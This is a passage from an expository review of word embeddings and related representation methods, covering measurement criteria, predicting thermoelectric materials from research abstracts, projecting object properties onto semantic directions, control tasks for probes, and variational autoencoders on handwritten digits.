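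These results do not cast doubt on documented shifts such as that of *broadcast* from sowing seeds to radio, which dictionaries confirm. The controls matter more for claims about thousands of words at once, where no one can check each change by hand and a small bias in the method can look like a general law. They matter less for the occupation scores, because sampling error seems unlikely to produce scores that track census figures.

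### What a measuring instrument needs

Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that the field has been improving embeddings for the wrong purpose, at least for social scientists. Developers choose the models that best predict or retrieve text. These models can use any information that helps, including punctuation and word frequency, but a scientist measuring attitudes wants those influences removed.

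Plisiecki proposes four criteria and a possible test for each. Distances and directions should have stable meanings that simple operations can recover, so cosines should stay about the same when one retrains the model on different parts of a corpus. Directions should be traceable to language, so people who see only the words nearest to a direction should agree on what it represents. Scores should respond to meaning and ignore surface features, which one could test by comparing the similarity of texts that share a meaning but differ in form with that of texts that look alike but differ in meaning. The encoders that placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters" would do badly on this test.

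The last criterion is that similarities should fit the way people organise concepts. Psychologists have found that people name and learn things most easily at a middle level, such as *chair* rather than *furniture* or *kitchen chair*. Similarity scores should therefore agree best with people's judgements of what is typical at that level. Plisiecki would not let this criterion override reliability.

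Contextual embeddings have difficulty meeting several of these requirements. Every layer of a language model mixes meaning with grammar and surface form, so it is hard to justify choosing one layer to measure. A word's occurrences form a large cloud of vectors instead of a few clusters that match its senses. Capital letters and punctuation can distort the distances between vectors, as word frequency does. Models that predict text better do not necessarily avoid these problems.

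Plisiecki replies that the older static embeddings already meet many of the criteria, especially the first two. With one vector per word, a researcher can average a list of words, draw a direction between two lists and find the nearest words. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation is also easier when the unit is a whole word. Static vectors average a word's senses together, but there is evidence that the senses can be partly separated again. Simple corrections also reduce the influence of dominant directions, and measures that average over many words are less affected by unstable neighbours.

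The historical studies support this only in part. Garg and colleagues' occupation scores kept their scale over eight decades, as the first criterion requires. But the criterion about surface features includes word frequency, and Dubossarsky and colleagues showed that frequency can produce an apparent law in static vectors too. A readable direction may also be incomplete, as the gender direction was. Plisiecki's tests might miss this, because the words nearest to a direction can make sense even when most of the relevant information lies elsewhere.

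### How far people share a meaning

A word vector averages over everyone who wrote the training corpus, so it cannot show whether they meant the same thing by the word. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tried to measure this directly. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts, including *plant*, *jacket* and *chess*, in 100 to 150 characters each. They used a sentence encoder to turn each definition into a vector, computed the dissimilarity (1 − cosine)/2 for every pair of people, and defined a concept's sharedness as 1 minus the expected dissimilarity.

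Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for *plant* to 0.847 for *jacket*. Broad concepts such as *plant*, *clothing* and *game* had the lowest values in their groups, and two other encoders ranked the nine concepts in much the same order. The numbers look high partly because of the scale. Even definitions of two different concepts, *rose* and *jacket*, had an average cosine of 0.33, which corresponds to a sharedness of 0.665. A value of 0.8 therefore does not mean that people share 80 percent of a meaning, and the differences among the nine concepts are large compared with the part of the scale that is actually used.

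Durstewitz and Buehler also estimated that between 65 and 73 percent of the variation between pairs comes from individuals whose definitions are consistently far from everyone else's. They interpret this as support for stable personal concepts. However, each person defined each concept only once, so someone who happened to write an odd sentence about jackets would be far from everyone else, just as someone with an unusual idea of a jacket would. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help separate odd wording from unusual concepts.

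The researchers tested whether the definitions predict behaviour. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a concept, for example a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for *plant*. The program predicted that they would choose the description closer to their own definition. It was right 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When participants answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer 89.3 percent of the time.

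Using a person's own definition improved the predictions only slightly. They were right 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent when they were based on another participant's definition. Always choosing the more popular description would have been right 72 percent of the time, according to the study's counts for each question.

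## Predicting thermoelectric materials from research abstracts

Historical embeddings recover associations that a period's writers put into their texts. Materials scientists have made the bolder claim that word vectors also contain knowledge no author had yet stated. The best-known evidence comes from Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity and can recover energy from waste heat. They ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the vector for the word *thermoelectric*. Many of the top materials had never been linked to that word in the abstracts, and researchers studied some of them as thermoelectrics years later.

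### From abstracts to a ranking

Tshitoyan and colleagues collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. They labelled about 1,100 by hand to train a classifier, which they used to select the 1.5 million abstracts about inorganic materials. Leaving out the rest improved the results. A model trained on Wikipedia, with about ten times as much text, did much worse on analogies from materials science. The team standardized chemical formulas, so that NiFe and Fe50Ni50 counted as the same word, and trained skip-gram vectors of 200 numbers.

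The program treated each formula as an ordinary word and had no information about chemistry. Even so, the five materials closest to LiCoO2, which is used in lithium-ion batteries, were all cathode materials for such batteries. A two-dimensional map of the elements' vectors resembled the periodic table.

Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by the cosine between each material's context vector and the centre-word vector of *thermoelectric*. Since skip-gram's scores approximate PMI, a high cosine roughly means that one would expect to find the material's formula near *thermoelectric*. They then removed every material that shared an abstract with *thermoelectric* or a related term, such as *Seebeck* or *thermopower*. The highest-ranked remaining materials were the predictions.

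### How an unstudied material gets a high score

A material that never appears with *thermoelectric* can still score high because the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table fill in the table's empty cells, as they did when the co-occurrences between months were deleted.

A made-up table shows the effect. A 1 means that a material and a term often occur together, and a 0 means that they never do:

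| | chalcogenide | band gap | thermoelectric |
|---|---|---|---|
| **material A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **material B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **material C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model has only one number for each material and one for each term, and approximates each cell of the table by multiplying the two. The squared error is smallest when A, B, *chalcogenide* and *band gap* each get 1.04, and C and *thermoelectric* each get 0.76. The table has a zero for C and *thermoelectric*, but the model's score is 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58, not far below the 0.79 that A and B each get with *thermoelectric*.

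CsAgGa2Se4 ranked third among the predictions made from the full corpus. Its vector fits contexts such as *chalcogenide*, *band gap*, *optoelectronic* and *photovoltaic applications*. Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, which are compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium. Most thermoelectrics also need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. Optoelectronic and photovoltaic materials, which convert between light and electricity, are often thermoelectrics too.

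This chain of words explains the ranking, but it does not give a physical reason why CsAgGa2Se4 should work well. Engineers rate a thermoelectric by its figure of merit,

zT = S²σT / κ

where S is the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference, σ the electrical conductivity, κ the thermal conductivity and T the temperature. A good thermoelectric therefore has to conduct electricity well and heat badly. A compound can fit all four contexts and still conduct too much heat to be useful.

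### Training only on the past

To test the predictions, Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a backtest, checking forecasts made from older abstracts against later ones. They chose a cutoff year, trained new vectors only on abstracts published before it, and ranked the materials that those abstracts had not linked to thermoelectrics. They then counted how many of the top 50 later appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword. They did this for 18 cutoff years, from 2001 to 2018.

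On average, a material in the top 50 of the ranking was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material, and three times as likely as a random material with a computed band gap above zero. The second comparison is stricter, because a chemist would already know to exclude materials without a band gap. An even stricter comparison would draw random materials from the chemical families that contain most known thermoelectrics, to show how much the ranking adds to knowing the family. However, Tshitoyan and colleagues report that some promising predictions came from outside the well-known families.

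The top five predictions for 2009 had varied outcomes. Researchers reported CuGaTe2 in 2012, and it became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested ReS2 and CdIn2Te4 as good thermoelectrics about eight or nine years after the cutoff. Nobody had studied the other two, HgZnTe and SmInO3, which contain toxic or expensive elements. ReS2 rose sharply in the ranking in 2015, around the time that researchers found a record zT in SnSe, another layered material. ReS2 itself had not changed, so its score depended partly on what researchers were writing about other materials.

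"Unstudied" here means only that no collected abstract mentioned the material with a thermoelectric keyword. When the team searched the wider literature by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full corpus, they found that researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics. This supports the ranking, since that research was outside the training text. But it also means that some hits in the backtest could be materials that someone had studied before the cutoff.

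Two other groups have rerun the backtest, and the main result has held up. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the future applications of any stoichiometric inorganic material*, trained the original method on text up to 2001 and checked its top 50 predictions against publications up to 2019. About 30 percent of the thermoelectric predictions had come true in this sense, as had 26 percent for dielectrics (electrical insulators) and 62 percent for photovoltaics. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, replicated the method as a baseline for their own, which had a higher hit rate.

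### What will be studied and what works

The backtest counts a prediction as a hit if researchers later published on the material as a thermoelectric, even if their abstract reported that it was a poor one. It therefore measures what people did study, whereas co-author Anubhav Jain said in Berkeley Lab's announcement of the 2019 study that the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

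Sourati and Evans built a network of papers, authors, materials and properties, and simulated random walks through it. A walk starts at a property such as thermoelectricity, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to a material or author in that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. They removed author names from the walks and trained word2vec on the remaining sequences as if they were sentences. For three energy-related properties, the resulting embeddings had roughly double the hit rate of the original method. Materials also tended to be "discovered" sooner when more of the same people had worked on both the material and the property.

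Knowing which materials are familiar to thermoelectrics researchers helps to predict what they will publish, whether or not those materials are any good, so the improvement did not require new information about chemistry. The original method does not simply favor the areas where most researchers work, however, because its predictions were spread more evenly across research communities than the new method's. Even walks that ignored authors and used only materials and properties beat the vectors trained on whole abstracts. Sourati and Evans suspect that the vaguer words in abstracts add noise.

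They then combined the text-based score with a measure of distance from the researchers who study a property, and varied the weight on distance. As the predictions moved further from familiar materials, the share that anyone later published fell quickly. The computed thermoelectric quality stayed high for longer, and over part of the range it was higher than the average for materials that people later published. An earlier version of the work, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), found some materials with strong computed scores that had no connection to thermoelectricity in the network. The backtest would count such materials as failures if nobody studied them.

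New ideas in materials science generally combine concepts that are already closely related. Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, built a network of concepts from 221,000 abstracts and examined which unconnected pairs appeared together for the first time between 2020 and 2022. Of the 307 new pairs in their test set, 290 (94 percent) were already linked to a common third concept, compared with 43 percent of all unconnected pairs. Word vectors also score materials by shared contexts, so they should be good at predicting which closely related concepts will be combined next, even when the combination proves unproductive.

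Publication counts are an even weaker test of the 50 predictions that Tshitoyan and colleagues published in 2019, because researchers may since have used that list to choose which materials to study.

### Checks against calculations and measurements

Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their ranking with computed power factors. The power factor, S²σ, is the part of zT that leaves out temperature and thermal conductivity, and physicists can estimate it from quantum-mechanical calculations. The team had computed values for 7,663 candidates that the abstracts had never linked to thermoelectrics. The ten highest-ranked candidates averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per square kelvin, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. A few very high values may account for much of the top ten's average, but all ten were above the mean for all candidates.

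This is better evidence than the publication counts that the vectors contain information about the materials themselves. However, it relies on computed power factors, which had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with laboratory measurements for 83 materials. The text-based ranking correlated better with the measurements, at 0.59 for power factor and 0.52 for zT. But researchers had already measured these materials, and the abstracts could have reflected the results. The higher correlation therefore shows that the vectors summarise known performance well, but it does not show that they predict the performance of untested materials.

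Later work has tested text-based vectors in the laboratory. Qu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Representation for Material Recommendation, Ranking, and Exploration*, used a language model to turn descriptions of 116,000 materials into vectors. They searched for materials similar to a known thermoelectric and ranked the results with a second model trained on measured properties. Of the materials they tested, CuZn2GaTe4 was promising straight away. Others did not perform well at first, though some had the low thermal conductivity that a thermoelectric needs. Because the ranking model learned from measurements, this success cannot be credited to unlabelled text alone. *Large Language Model Assisted Discovery of Optimal Dopants for Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance* (2026) likewise trains a predictor of zT on language-model vectors, and checks its candidates by simulation.

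Zhang and Stricker (2026), in *From Word2Vec to Transformers*, came closer to testing the original idea. They used sets of alloys and oxides whose performance as catalysts had already been measured, and represented each composition by a weighted average of its elements' word vectors. Without using the measurements, they kept the compositions with the most extreme combinations of similarity to *conductivity* and *dielectric*. In the largest set, word2vec kept 391 of 4,026 compositions, including one that matched the best performer. A random selection of that size would include the single best composition about one time in ten. But in a set of silver, palladium and platinum alloys, the best composition word2vec kept was 23 percent worse than the best available. Word2vec often did as well as newer language models while keeping fewer candidates. The filter keeps compositions at both the conductive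 and dielectric extremes, so it doesn't predict which extreme will perform better.

The ranking may also depend on the choice of corpus. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, trained separate sets of word vectors on papers from chemistry, physics and materials science. The nearest neighbours of the chemical elements differed substantially between the sets, but a model trained to predict compound stability did about equally well with any of them. A ranking by cosine similarity has no trained model to correct for these differences.

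### Unseen materials and language models

The original method cannot rank a material missing from its training text, because that material has no vector. Wu and colleagues addressed this by training a second network to reconstruct a material's word vector from the characters in its formula. Their best model had a hit rate of 66 percent for thermoelectrics among new materials, higher than for materials already in the text. However, they drew these candidates from papers published after the cutoff, so somebody had gone on to make or study every one of them. A forecaster at the time would have had to choose from a much larger set of possible formulas, most of which would never appear in a paper.

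The method is also limited because it gives each formula only one vector. Qu and colleagues note that the reported zT of lead telluride ranges from 0.10 to 1.56, depending on small additions of other elements. The 2026 review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* still calls the 2019 study the defining demonstration of its approach, but lists fixed word vectors among the main limits of such models.

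Language models can use context, but they are harder to backtest. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train new vectors for every cutoff year, while most language models have been trained on text from long after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that the answer can leak even if the exact question never appears in the training text, because later events influence both the outcome and what people write. A model trained on text from 2020 might rank CuGaTe2 highly for 2009 because its training text describes the material's success.

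Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, dealt with this by training a separate encoder from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only papers, patents and web pages available by that year. They also rebuilt the list of word pieces each year, since a list built from later text may include terms that were not yet common. These encoders generally matched or beat earlier scientific encoders trained without date limits. They would allow a fairer repeat of the thermoelectric backtest with contextual embeddings, at least for recent years.

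*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting more broadly, by asking six language models about scientific advances after their training data ended. One of them, GPT-5.4, picked the correct mechanism from four options 79 percent of the time, but all six were close to chance when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date. Such questions are harder than the thermoelectric backtest, in which a list of 50 materials succeeds if it contains more hits than a random list.

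## Object properties read off word vectors

The thermoelectric ranking used only a material's closeness to a single word. Psychologists and linguists have asked whether word vectors also contain ordinary facts about the things words name, such as that elephants are large or that ravens are birds. No single number in the vector for *raven* stands for *bird*, so researchers need a procedure to extract the fact, and that procedure can add information that wasn't in the vectors.

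### Animals on a line from small to large

Dolphins and alligators are about equally big but not equally dangerous, and a single cosine similarity between their word vectors cannot express both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues therefore drew a separate line through the embedding space for each property (*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, 2022). One line runs from words for small to words for large, another from words for safe to words for dangerous, and each animal has a position on each line.

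For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of the vectors for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and averaged the nine differences. If d is the resulting direction, the animal's score is its projection onto d:

score(animal) = (animal · d) / ‖d‖

Suppose the vector d is (3, 4), which has length 5. The word *elephant* at (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and *mouse* at (1, −1) scores (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2. Bolukbasi and colleagues used much the same operation to place occupations between *he* and *she*.

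Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors from 42 billion words of web text. They tested 52 combinations of nine categories (including animals, cities and clothing) with 17 properties. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale between the same words that defined the line. The scores from the vectors had a median correlation of 0.47 with the average ratings. In the median combination, they put 65 percent of pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also shuffled the item names 10,000 times to check whether the results could be due to chance, and 32 of the 52 combinations passed this test on both measures.

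Correlations were highest for gender, at 0.94 for first names and 0.92 for professions. For animals, the correlation was 0.79 for wetness, 0.67 for size and 0.60 for danger, but only 0.08 for intelligence and 0.07 for weight. For cities, it was 0.71 for danger and −0.16 for cost. Disagreement among the raters explains few of the low correlations, since the median agreement between two halves of the raters was 0.94.

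The result for weight is surprising because big animals are usually heavy, so a table of facts about animals would rank them similarly by size and weight. The scores instead depend on how writers use the words at the ends of each line, and words such as *heavy* and *light* have many uses unrelated to weight. Both ends of a line also matter. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

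Grand and colleagues conclude that word vectors explicitly represent a wealth of world knowledge, and Durstewitz and Buehler cite this result to support using embeddings to measure people's concepts. But a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22 percent of the variance in the ratings. The ratings are also people's beliefs about animals, not measurements of the animals, so the comparison shows that the texts reflect some widely shared beliefs.

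### Directions fitted to human ratings

A direction fitted to people's ratings might find a property that the line between opposites misses. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this with the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected. When they used all the ratings, the fit was perfect for every combination of category and property. It was also perfect every time after they scrambled the ratings, so that *tiger* might get the danger rating of *butterfly*.

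Most categories have about 50 words, while each vector has 300 numbers. Fitting a direction therefore means solving about 50 equations with 300 unknowns, which generally have an exact solution whatever the ratings are. So how well a direction fits the words used to find it is no evidence about the vectors.

With GloVe vectors, directions fitted only to ratings got 54 percent of comparisons right on new words, compared with 64 percent for lines between opposites and 49 percent for random scores. A method that combined ratings with opposites got 80 percent, and it beat the lines between opposites for every combination in the final analysis. Those lines had ranked ants as larger than seals and greatly exaggerated the size of mammoths, perhaps because *mammoth* also means huge.

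The figure of 80 percent exaggerates what the combined method learned about new words, because most of the comparisons are between a new word and a training word. A program that had the training words in the right order and gave every new word the average rating would get about 75 percent of these comparisons right without using the new words' vectors. It would make mistakes only about training words that lie between the new word's true position and the middle, which is a quarter of them on average. The squared errors also suggest a modest gain. On the standardised scale of the ratings, guessing the average for every word gives a squared error of about 1, and the combined method's was typically 0.7.

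### Predicting lists of features

Property inference, a more ambitious method, trains a regression to predict from a word's vector a whole list of properties that people associate with the word. The lists come from feature norms, which psychologists compile by asking people to describe concepts. In the McRae norms, up to 30 people listed the properties of each of 541 things. Their descriptions of *raven* include *bird*, *animal* and *scavenger*. The norms contain 2,526 different features, with an average of 13.4 per concept. For the Binder norms, people instead rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each of 534 words relates to each of 62 features, such as *taste* and *bright*.

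Several earlier studies had taken accurate predictions as evidence that the vectors contain the properties. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this inference on BERT's input embeddings, the fixed vectors of 768 numbers that BERT looks up for each word or word piece before processing the context.

Their main method, partial least squares regression, compresses the 768 numbers into a few combinations that vary together with the features, then predicts every feature as a weighted sum of these combinations. For the McRae norms, 25 combinations worked best. Earlier studies often used many more, which let the regression memorise its training examples. With 300 combinations, it scored 0.79 on the words it had trained on and 0.24 on new ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore tested every model on words left out of its training. A small neural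 network gave much the same results as the regression.

To score a prediction for the McRae norms, they took the ten features with the highest predicted values and computed

F1 = 2 × hits / (10 + number of features people listed)

For a concept with 13 listed features, getting three of ten predicted features right gives a score of 6/23, or 0.26. The average over the real norms was 0.25, so the regression typically got about three of its ten right. For the Binder ratings, the score was the rank correlation between predicted and real values.

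They also measured neighbourhood accuracy, the share of each test word's ten nearest neighbours by real features that are also among its ten nearest by predicted features.

The controls replaced the real features with meaningless ones. One gave each concept the same number of features as before, but chose them at random. Another set every value to the difference in length between the word and the feature's name, so *raven* and *bright* got 1. A third filled the table with random numbers. A separate test predicted the norms from the norms themselves to find a ceiling.

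| Target | McRae, F1 | Binder, correlation | McRae, neighbours | Binder, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Word-length differences | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Real features predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

In another experiment, they scrambled only the category labels in the McRae norms. For example, *raven* might have its labels *bird*, *animal* and *scavenger* replaced with *fruit*, *musical instrument* and *building*. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

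Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the regression recovers which concepts are alike, but not the properties that make them alike. They also warn against comparing scores across sets of norms to decide which kind of knowledge the vectors capture best, because each set has its own maximum achievable score.

### Sparse lists and misleading scores

The controls do not all support this conclusion equally well. The low ceiling of 0.27 comes partly from the sparseness of the McRae norms, in which 67 percent of the features belong to only one concept. If that concept is in the test set, the regression has never seen the feature. But these features make up only about 23 percent of the entries in the lists, which leaves about ten others for the average concept, so they cannot explain the low ceiling by themselves. The regression also has to compress all 2,526 features into 25 numbers, and has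 few examples of most of them. The ceiling therefore applies to this regression on this dataset, and BERT's 0.25 means that its vectors worked nearly as well in the regression as the real features did.

The shuffled features probably reached an F1 of 0.10 because shuffling kept common features common, so the regression could gain by predicting the same few features for every concept. If all 2,526 features were equally likely, ten guesses would produce about 0.05 hits and an F1 of about 0.005. The neighbourhood scores also suggest that BERT's vectors did not help to predict random facts. They were 0.19 for both shuffled and random targets, which is the score expected by chance when each test set has about 54 concepts (10 of the other 53). So 0.10 is a reasonable baseline for the McRae norms, and the real score is well above it.

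In a follow-up, *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) write that the shuffled features score nearly as high as the real ones. But in their table, the shuffled and real features score 0.10 and 0.25 on the McRae norms, 0.06 and 0.18 on a larger set of norms, and 0.30 and 0.74 on the Binder ratings.

Scrambling the category labels is also less damaging than it appears, because most of a concept's features stay in place, and many of them, such as having wings or feathers, still indicate the category. An average over all features cannot show whether the regression could predict *bird*. Testing that would require scoring the category labels separately, before and after scrambling.

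The word-length control shows that a regression could get a high rank correlation by predicting the same average values for every word. *Sun* differs in length from *taste*, *bright* and *temperature* by 2, 3 and 8 letters, and *raven* differs from them by 0, 1 and 6, so the features rank in the same order for both words. A long feature name will differ in length from most words, so the average values would give the correct ranking for most of them. Some of the 0.74 for the real ratings may arise in the same way, because some features probably get higher ratings than others for most words. Subtracting each feature's average before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

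Neighbourhood accuracy separates the real ratings from word length better, with scores of 0.56 for the ratings and 0.30 for word length. But 0.30 is above the chance level of 0.19, so BERT's vectors evidently contain some information about word length. This is plausible, since common words tend to be short. With the neural network, the McRae neighbourhood scores were 0.36 for the real features and 0.33 for word length. The measure can show that the vectors contain information about a target, but not that the target is related to the objects the words name.

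### Why similar words get similar predictions

The conclusion that the regression recovers only which concepts are alike has better support in the mathematics of regression. In ordinary linear regression, the predicted feature list for a new word is a weighted sum of the lists for the training words:

list(raven) = w₁ × list(crow) + w₂ × list(sparrow) + w₃ × list(apple) + …

The weights depend only on the word vectors, not on the features. Suppose the weights for predicting the features of *raven* are 0.5 for *crow*, 0.4 for *sparrow* and 0.1 for *apple*. If people called crows and sparrows birds, *bird* gets a predicted value of 0.9. *Black* gets 0.5, because only the crow is black. Partial least squares also uses the features to choose which combinations of the vectors' numbers to keep, so its weights depend partly on the features, but its predictions are still weighted sums of this kind.

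Suppose someone swapped the labels *bird* and *fruit* throughout the norms, so that crows and sparrows were fruit and apples were birds. The regression would then predict that ravens are fruit, with the same accuracy as before. Its success shows that the vectors place *raven* with *crow* and *sparrow*, but the label for what they share comes from the people who wrote the lists.

This argument applies to any method that learns a property from labelled examples, so it doesn't show that the vectors lack information about the property. If a regression on the vectors reliably separates birds from everything else, even when tested on birds it has never seen, the vectors contain enough information to tell that ravens are birds. A harder test would use properties that vary among similar things. Penguins resemble other birds but cannot fly, so a prediction based only on similar birds would often get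 them wrong.

### Whether projection avoids the objection

Semantic projection avoids several of these problems because it does not learn from the ratings. Grand and colleagues fixed the line in advance, so they could not have fitted it to scrambled ratings. As a control, they shuffled the item names. They also compared items within one category on one property at a time, so a feature rated highly for every word gave them no advantage. Relabelling is not a problem either, because the vectors for *small* and *large* determine which end of the line is which.

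But a line between opposites may mostly measure a general difference between good and bad, as may have happened with the lines used to score social groups as friendly or smart. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) projected words onto lines such as *kind* to *cruel* in the embeddings of large language models. The scores correlated highly with human ratings, but only three dimensions accounted for most of the variation across the lines. People's ratings on such scales overlap in a similar way.

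Grand and colleagues found that their lines for different properties had an average cosine of only 0.095. This suggests less overlap, though positive and negative cosines could have cancelled out. A more specific control would be to test whether the danger line predicts danger ratings better than the other lines do.

Overlap between lines also affects what a model does. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 such lines in two of Meta's Llama models with human ratings of 360 words, then altered the models' internal vectors along one line at a time. These changes also affected other properties, and the cosine between two lines strongly predicted the size and direction of this spillover. Both the spillover and the intended effects were smaller in the larger model, which suggests that it is less sensitive to such changes in general. The experiment shows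 that altering the vectors along a line affects the model's behaviour, which projection alone cannot show.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes, the small models used to recover dates from language models' vectors, can also add information that isn't in the vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that the vectors encode the property or only that the probe has learned the task.

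Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the contextual embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so *dog* might always be a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

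A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random tags right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 percent of the real tags and 92.8 percent of the random tags right. Its selectivity was 4.5 points, so the extra accuracy on the real tags may come from the probe. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely affected accuracy on the real tags but lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 percent.

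Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 percent against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

The random features in property inference test for something slightly different. Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise because most words in the test sentences also occurred in training. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested on new words, where memorisation doesn't help, so their shuffled control measures how much of the regression's score comes from the overall shape of the data. Subtracting the control's score leaves 0.15 for the McRae norms and 0.44 for the Binder ratings. Subtracting the word-length score instead would leave only 0.03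 for the Binder ratings, but that is a poor measure of selectivity because word length is not random and the vectors contain some information about it.

A probe's accuracy on random labels is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe got 74.5 percent of randomly assigned tags right, only about 20 points below its real accuracy, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. If a vector identifies its word, it also indirectly identifies any label attached to that word. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the vectors encode the real property.

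Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check for a different shortcut. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

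A similar control would help with feature norms. One could shuffle feature lists within a category, such as birds or tools, rather than among all concepts, so that *raven* might receive the features of *penguin*. If the regression did just as well with the shuffled lists, its success would come from category information, such as that a raven is a bird. A clear drop in performance would mean that the vectors also distinguish a raven from other birds.

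## Variation within a class of handwritten digits, shown by generative models

Two handwritten digits labelled *3* can differ in slant, stroke thickness and the shape of their loops, and the label records none of this. To compile feature norms for digits, psychologists would have to ask people to list such differences. A generative model can learn them from unlabelled images and draw them, so people can see even the differences that nobody has a name for. Much of the work on digits uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

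### How a variational autoencoder learns

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a generative model made of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while its code may have only eight numbers.

For each coordinate of the code, the encoder computes a mean μ and a spread σ. The program then draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets the coordinate to

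z = μ + σε

From these coordinates the decoder computes how likely each pixel is to be white. Training adjusts both networks to increase

log p(image | z) − KL

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the original image well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal distribution. Each coordinate contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

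A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL penalty of zero but carries no information about the image. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is much more informative and has a penalty of 3.81. Every detail the encoder passes on therefore adds to the penalty.

Without this penalty, the encoder could give every image a code far from all the others, with almost no noise, and the codes in between might not decode to anything recognisable. The penalty makes the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes gets a code that fits another image better. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that this confusion adds least to the reconstruction error when the two images look alike. Similar images therefore end up with similar codes.

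In a latent sweep, the researcher encodes an image of a 3, moves one coordinate in steps from −3 to 3, and decodes the result at each step. If the digit leans further to the right each time and nothing else changes, the researcher will probably name the coordinate "slant". The sweep is direct evidence about the decoder, but it is evidence about handwriting only to the extent that the decoder's images resemble real ones.

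Sweeping one coordinate does not always change a single factor smoothly. Burgess and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread these two factors over four coordinates. In places, a small step along one coordinate made the dot jump or produced an image with two dots.

### InfoGAN and β-VAE

Researchers call a code disentangled if each coordinate responds to one factor, such as slant, and hardly at all to the others. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proposed two methods for learning such codes without labels.

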